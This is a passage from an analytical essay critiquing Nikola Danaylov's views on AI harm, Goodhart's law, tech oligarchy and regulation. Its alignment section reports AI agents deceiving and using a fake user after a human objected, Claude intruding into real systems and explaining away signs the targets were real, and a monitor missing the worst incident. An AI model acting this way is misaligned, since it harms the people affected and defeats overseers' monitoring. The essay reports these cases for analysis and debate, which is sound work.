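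In the same essay he calls the argument over whether AI is advancing too fast "almost beside the point", because direction matters more than speed. But speed is central to his 2021 theory. If the danger is that power grows faster than wisdom, slowing the growth of power would narrow the gap, even if nobody changed direction.

### Harm without bad intentions

A reader of that essay asked him whether a system could keep producing bad outcomes when everyone meant well and nothing was broken. Two days later, in *The Why Is a Discipline* (2026), he answered that it could. He said this was the most dangerous kind of harm because nobody is at fault.

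His first case is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to screen job applications without human prejudice. The company trained it on ten years of its own hiring records, mostly of men, and the tool learned to mark down any CV containing the word "women's", as in "captain of the women's chess club". His second case is YouTube, whose engineers used watch time as a measure of how much people valued a video. The software learned to hold attention, and according to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, it led viewers from mainstream politics towards conspiracy theories. Danaylov acknowledges later research that found users' own choices explained much of this, but he maintains that watch time was the wrong thing to maximise.

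He explains both cases by the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's more specific original, which says that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". On this version, the measure has to work at first and then fail because someone uses it as a target. YouTube fits, since what people watch tends to reflect what they like until software starts searching for whatever keeps them watching. Amazon fits less well, because its records were biased before anybody used them as a target. Its hiring tool is a case of the magnifying mirror, since it drew on the company's past records, which were mostly of men.

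The YouTube case is harder to describe as a mirror, and so is Danaylov's account of AI companies. He says they optimise for benchmark scores as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for usefulness, which is a proxy for human flourishing. Each step adds error, he argues, until the system is pursuing "something nobody at the lab actually believes in". If so, the system doesn't reflect anyone's values. By 2026, then, he was describing a kind of harm for which he blames nobody, although in 2021 he had wanted humanity to take the blame for what its technology does.

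Manheim and Garrabrant classified the ways over-optimised systems go wrong eight years before Danaylov's essay, so he had arrived at an idea that AI safety researchers already used. He does not say that this changes his opinion of people who warn about AI, but he does revise his own motto. He had long argued that technology needs a good why, and he now adds that a good why is not enough unless people keep examining it for as long as the system runs.

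### Is technology neutral?

Danaylov wrote in "The AI Paradox", "The technology is neutral. The direction is not." This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that social media is anti-social in its "structural incentives" and that AI is following the same pattern. In his August essay against Kurzweil, he concedes that the historians are right that technology is "never neutral clay". He writes that East and West built different machines, which "pushed back on their makers", but that the deciding factor was never in the hardware.

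The August position is more defensible, and it is closer to what he said in 2021 about a mirror with its own biases. On this view, a technology makes some outcomes easier than others, but people still decide which ones happen. That may not apply to AI, because his evidence comes from machines such as steel mills and railways. Unlike those machines, AI agents choose what to do next, at least in the steps they take towards a goal, so they can resist their makers in ways a railway can't.

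### The case from alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment researchers think that training can produce harmful aims even if the people involved are decent and careful. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever inside the model produced the outputs they reward. A model whose aim is to help people will score well, but so will one whose aim is to please its raters or to get a high score. Developers see the same good behaviour from all three until a situation arises in which the aims lead to different actions, such as a chance to cheat.

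This differs from AI-ism because the AI wouldn't need to believe it was superior. It could harm people just because they were in the way. Danaylov's comparison with animals arguably fits this better than it fits his own account, since most people who eat fish do so because they want fish, not because they have a theory of human supremacy.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, gave a stark version of the warning in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano told the audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano's reason was that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent posted malicious code and then, when a human objected, lied and used a fake user to argue its case.

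Days later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. According to Patel's summary, fixing the ways models cheat should help for the next few generations, but Christiano gives no single current method better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. These figures are one expert's judgement, not measurements, but they are still awkward for the claim that such people misunderstand the issue, since Christiano helped to design the training in question. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

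The experimental evidence is more mixed. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes work by Owain Evans, whose team gave language models a small amount of training on a narrow task and found that they then praised dictators and offered malicious advice. In the best-known version, the training material was computer code with security flaws, which had nothing to do with dictators. Danaylov could fairly answer that the models had learned about dictators from human writing, which fits his view of AI as a mirror. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. The company found recklessness and a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no single cause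 in training.

### His best reply

Danaylov could draw a good reply to Christiano from *The Why Is a Discipline*. People choose what to reward, and they decide to release a system before they know how to check what it has learned. In the Anthropic tests, people set the task of breaking into computers and left the connection open. Even Christiano's warning is partly about human conduct. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too poor to prevent theft. A machine with a dangerous aim would still result from human haste, and Danaylov could say that this is what he meant by power outrunning wisdom.

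This is a convincing account of who is responsible, but it doesn't show that better people would be enough. Even wise, kind and unhurried staff who re-examined their purpose every morning, as he recommends, would have to find out whether their company's model had the same purpose, and its behaviour might not show this. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Examining a model's purpose requires technical tools that the model cannot mislead.

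There is also some evidence that improving the AI itself helps. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still high. The company thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, though it is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. A change in human nature presumably does not explain it. Danaylov could accept all this and still hold that people are responsible for what AI does, but he would have to withdraw his claim that those who warn about AI have misunderstood the problem.

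## Whose power over AI does he fear, and what does he want done?

Danaylov fears the owners of AI more than AI itself. He thinks a few companies and very rich people are gaining power that voters cannot check, and he wants governments to stay free to regulate them. But his main remedy is for people to become morally wiser before they build more powerful machines.

### Neotechnocracy

Danaylov uses the word "neotechnocracy" for rule by those who own and build the dominant technology. He set out the idea in December 2019 in a short speech at a Toronto meetup, posted as *Nikola Danaylov at Dark Futures* (2019). He begins with a 2016 road trip through California, on which he and his wife drove into Los Angeles past camps of homeless people. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of Singularity University, had argued in his book *Abundance* that capital, technology and the right people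 could solve humanity's grand challenges. California probably had more of all three than anywhere else, yet Danaylov found poverty, drought and crumbling infrastructure there. He says that California is the poorest state in America after adjusting for the cost of living, with perhaps one person in four at or below the poverty line.

He is right about the ranking, but his figure was out of date. California had the highest poverty rate of any state for most of the 2010s on the US Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which accounts for housing costs, taxes and benefits. The rate was close to 24 per cent early in the decade and had fallen to about 18 per cent by the time of the speech. Danaylov had given it as 20.6 per cent in a March 2017 essay, *Why the politics of the future is technology*. He also says that *Abundance* came out two years before his trip, but it came out four years before,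 in 2012.

California's example shows that wealth and technology are not enough. But the state ranks so badly mainly because its housing is expensive, and housing prices depend heavily on local planning rules. This supports Danaylov's view that politics matters more than technology, but offers less support for his claim that technology companies are to blame for the state's condition.

He compares those companies to the mining and oil companies of the 20th century, but says the new ones extract personal data and damage society instead of nature. He calls this data colonialism. His worst example is Myanmar, where he says Facebook powered a genocide that killed 10,000 people and made a million refugees. He also argues that a company that knows from its data what people hope for and fear can steer what they read and buy, and eventually whom they marry and how they vote.

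Danaylov says the companies sell this data, but Google and Facebook mostly keep it and sell advertisers the chance to reach particular people. That arguably helps his case, since the companies also keep the power the data gives them. The step from data to control is weaker, because predicting that someone will buy running shoes is different from making them do it, and experiments on political advertising usually find only small effects on votes. Companies have more influence over what people see, because they decide what appears in a feed or a search result. That influence is reason enough to worry, even without the claim about marriage.

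He subtitled the speech "The Future is Worse than You Think", but he ends by calling that claim just as ridiculous as Diamandis's claim that it is better, because people have not yet made the future. He uses "neotechnocracy" to describe where things are heading if nobody intervenes.

### Other people with machines

In the speech, Danaylov also gives a warning from Frank Herbert's 1965 novel *Dune* that he has repeated for years. Long before the novel begins, people handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, and other people who had machines enslaved them. Danaylov returns to the warning in *AI Matters. Character and Culture Matter More!* (2024), alongside C. S. Lewis's remark that every new power people win is also a power over people.

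In *Dune Is Not What You Think* (2026), he extends the warning to cover prophets. Herbert's hero, Paul Atreides, leads a desert people against an empire, and they come to worship him as a god. His holy war then kills more than 60 billion people. Danaylov concludes that people who let a machine or a messiah think for them end up enslaved.

The warning depends on machines obeying their owners. If they didn't, owning them would bring little power, and the main danger would be the loss of control that alignment researchers describe.

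The 2019 speech is mostly about data and advertising, but Danaylov made a more specific argument about AI in the 2017 essay. He wrote that owners of capital used to need workers, so workers could bargain for a share of what they produced, but that AI and robots could let the very rich control labour as well as capital. He imagined trillionaires with private armies of robot workers and soldiers. He repeated the passage almost word for word in *Chapter 12* (2021), the politics chapter of his online book.

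This is his best reason for thinking that AI differs from earlier sources of wealth. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and workers who will turn up, and both can refuse. Obedient machines would remove that check. In both texts Danaylov supports his case with a line about freedom and the distribution of power. He credits it to Elon Musk, one of the few dozen people whose power worries Danaylov, but Musk was quoting the Victorian historian Lord Acton.

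In his May 2026 essay on the "hammer" of AI, Danaylov writes that the companies that own AI "eventually own everything else" and, following the journalist Karen Hao, describes them as empires. Concentrated power is one of ten harms he lists, and most of the others affect users. He thinks that people who rely on machines for judgement, skill and imagination lose their own, that they accept answers from systems nobody can audit, and that fabricated images and voices are destroying any shared sense of what is real. He also expects work to lose its meaning when a machine does it.

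Danaylov mostly asserts these harms without giving evidence. Some of them are relevant to his fear of the owners, because people who have lost the habit of judging for themselves are presumably easier to rule. But it doesn't follow that the owners of AI will own everything else. Every business needs electricity, but electricity companies don't own every business, because regulators or competitors limit what they can charge. Whether AI companies face similar limits depends on how many of them there are and what the law lets them do.

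### What he asks of governments

In February 2025, Danaylov's *IASEAI'25 vs. The AI Action Summit* (2025) compared two meetings that had just taken place in Paris. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence held the first. According to Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), many speakers there warned that AI was advancing faster than the government frameworks meant to reduce its risks, and the meeting ended with a ten-point call to action. At the second, a summit of governments, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes a turn to "boosterism". Danaylov seems to prefer the first meeting, but he concludes that neither side is entirely right or wrong and proposes no policy of his own.

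Four months later he was much less even-handed. Congress was considering a budget measure to stop states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Digital Journal quotes the wording, which covered "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" as well as automated decision systems. Writing as Socrates (2025), in *Above the Law*, Danaylov called it a power grab. He pointed out that the heads of the big technology companies had publicly asked for regulation while their companies spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying against it. The companies said that a patchwork of state laws would raise costs and hold America back in a race with China. He thought they wanted immunity, and he warned that a "neo-technocracy" could replace democracy.

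Danaylov asks readers to imagine a car that kills a pedestrian because nobody trained its AI to recognise one, with no one held responsible. This example overstates what the measure would have done. It made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable products, so the pedestrian's family could presumably still have sued the carmaker. His description of the measure as a blank cheque is more accurate, because it would have taken power from the states without replacing their rules with federal ones. Companies can reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, but the solution is to write one good set of federal rules.

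*AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal think tank LawAI, also argues for a middle course, in which the federal government would override fairly narrow kinds of state law as the need arises, over a period of years. It says that America has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. If that is right, a federal override is not in itself a power grab, and its breadth and timing matter more.

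The Senate rejected the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. Danaylov added an update in December 2025, after President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He wrote that the order pursued the same objective through a different mechanism.

He mostly asks governments to keep their power to act. He wants transparency, oversight and someone to hold accountable, and he suggests separating Big Tech from the state as America separates church from state. He doesn't say what companies should have to disclose, who should inspect them, or what should happen to those that fail.

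### Leaving ChatGPT for Claude

In March 2026 he tried to put pressure on OpenAI directly by cancelling ChatGPT. Writing as Socrates (2026), in *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude*, he said he switched because of the companies' values, not their technology. By his account, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could not "in good conscience" agree, and OpenAI took the deal within hours. Danaylov's objection was unsurprising, since he had written his master's thesis on machines that decide who dies.

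OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the deal differently. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. By his account, both companies claimed to set much the same limits, and the question is how firmly each would have bound the Pentagon to them. Danaylov may be right that OpenAI's terms were weaker, but readers can't tell from his post because it doesn't mention OpenAI's safeguards.

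He also cites the $25 million that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given to a political fund supporting Trump, OpenAI's preparations to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and its estimate that about half a million users a week showed signs of mania or psychosis. Danaylov tells customers, "Right now, you have a vote," and argues that they have leverage over a company that loses three times as much as it earns. He says more than 1.5 million people had already cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT.

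The post is hard to reconcile with *Above the Law*, where he objected to power in the hands of the "unelected, unaccountable few". Anthropic's executives are also unelected, and he praised them for refusing an elected government. He could fairly answer that declining to supply a surveillance tool is very different from ruling people, and that such a tool is more dangerous in the hands of a state with an army. But nothing obliges Anthropic to refuse next time, and customers who have moved to Claude still depend on a private company's judgement. Less than three weeks later, in his essay on *Dune*, he gave the moral of Herbert's novels as "Don't create the messiah you hope will save you from the empire!", but he did not apply it to Anthropic, his new supplier.

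Anthropic's critics judge it much more harshly than Danaylov does, and say it warns about the dangers of AI while racing to build it. Both could be right, since a company can refuse surveillance work and still build dangerous systems too fast. But in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Danaylov left this out of a post that asked readers to choose a company by its values. No later title in Singularity Weblog's index, which runs to July 2026, mentions either company.

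### Ethics before technology

Danaylov's general remedy predates these disputes. In *It's Ethics. Not Tech Ethics* (2024), he writes that there is no such thing as tech ethics, only ethics and "bullshit ethics". Citing the Greek *ēthos*, meaning character, he argues that ethics is a way of life, so a principle nobody can live by isn't ethics. He accuses AI ethicists of spending 90 per cent of their time on the details of particular tools and less than 10 per cent on the foundations. He wants to reverse the ratio, and recommends that readers turn to the philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome.

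He makes the same case about AI itself in the 2024 essay on character and culture, where he says that people who worry about controlling AI "have it backward" because humanity is the species out of control. Two months later, in *HumAInity Is Genius, But Where's the Wisdom?* (2024), he adds that a few enlightened individuals are no longer enough. He calls for collective wisdom, which he thinks requires a cultural shift towards self-discipline.

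Part of Danaylov's remedy is to teach the arts and humanities alongside science and engineering. In "The AI Paradox", Socrates cites the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who warned in 1959 that the sciences and the humanities were drifting apart. Socrates argues that a civilisation fluent in only one of them cannot think clearly about either. Danaylov also told Philosophy Portal that developers should consider ethics at the outset instead of adding it as a "band-aid", and that one way to judge a technology is to ask whether it produces more freedom or less. In another essay, he concedes that he may be "just a naive romantic".

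### Can character keep up?

His question about freedom works well in flagrant cases such as mass surveillance, where the answer is clear. A company that asked it sincerely would turn that work down. The question is less useful to a lawmaker deciding whether schools may use AI to mark exams. The software might free teachers from hours of marking but leave pupils with no one to appeal to, and Danaylov gives no way of weighing one person's freedom against another's. The question also doesn't help a laboratory decide how much testing a model needs before release. That depends on facts about the model, the sort of detail he wants ethicists to spend less time on.

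Danaylov accepts bioethics as a legitimate branch of ethics and says it made progress because it started from a strong foundation, but the history is more complicated. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had for decades left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. In 1974 Congress passed a law requiring committees to review research on human subjects. The law also created a commission, which published the underlying principles in the Belmont Report in 1979. So the committees came before the principles, and they are meant to protect patients even from a researcher with a bad character.

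Speed is a bigger problem. In his 2021 keynote, Danaylov wanted humanity to become "exponential" in wisdom, ethics and compassion. By March 2026, he was writing that intelligence scales and wisdom does not. If the later view is right, a remedy that relies on wisdom will keep falling further behind intelligence. A school could add philosophy to its timetable within a few years, but its pupils would need decades to reach positions of authority, and they might not behave any better once they did. Danaylov himself includes artists and writers among the gifted people who made a mess of their lives.

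Laws can work faster, as Danaylov explains in *Chapter 12*. He compares politics to the World Cup, where only one team can win, but all accept the rules and even the losers are better off for playing. He argues that rules also decide whether the gains from technology spread or concentrate. Rules are a better answer to neotechnocracy than self-mastery, because even owners with no character would have to obey them. The people who write and enforce the rules still need character, especially if he is right about the lobbying, but this approach requires wisdom from far fewer people than self-mastery does.

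His support for regulation therefore fills part of the gap, but he says little about what the rules should be. LawAI's proposal, "radical optionality", is more usable. It advises governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need in an emergency. A legislature could begin by funding inspectors and requiring companies to report accidents. The plan should suit Danaylov, who won't say when AGI will arrive, because it depends only on a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
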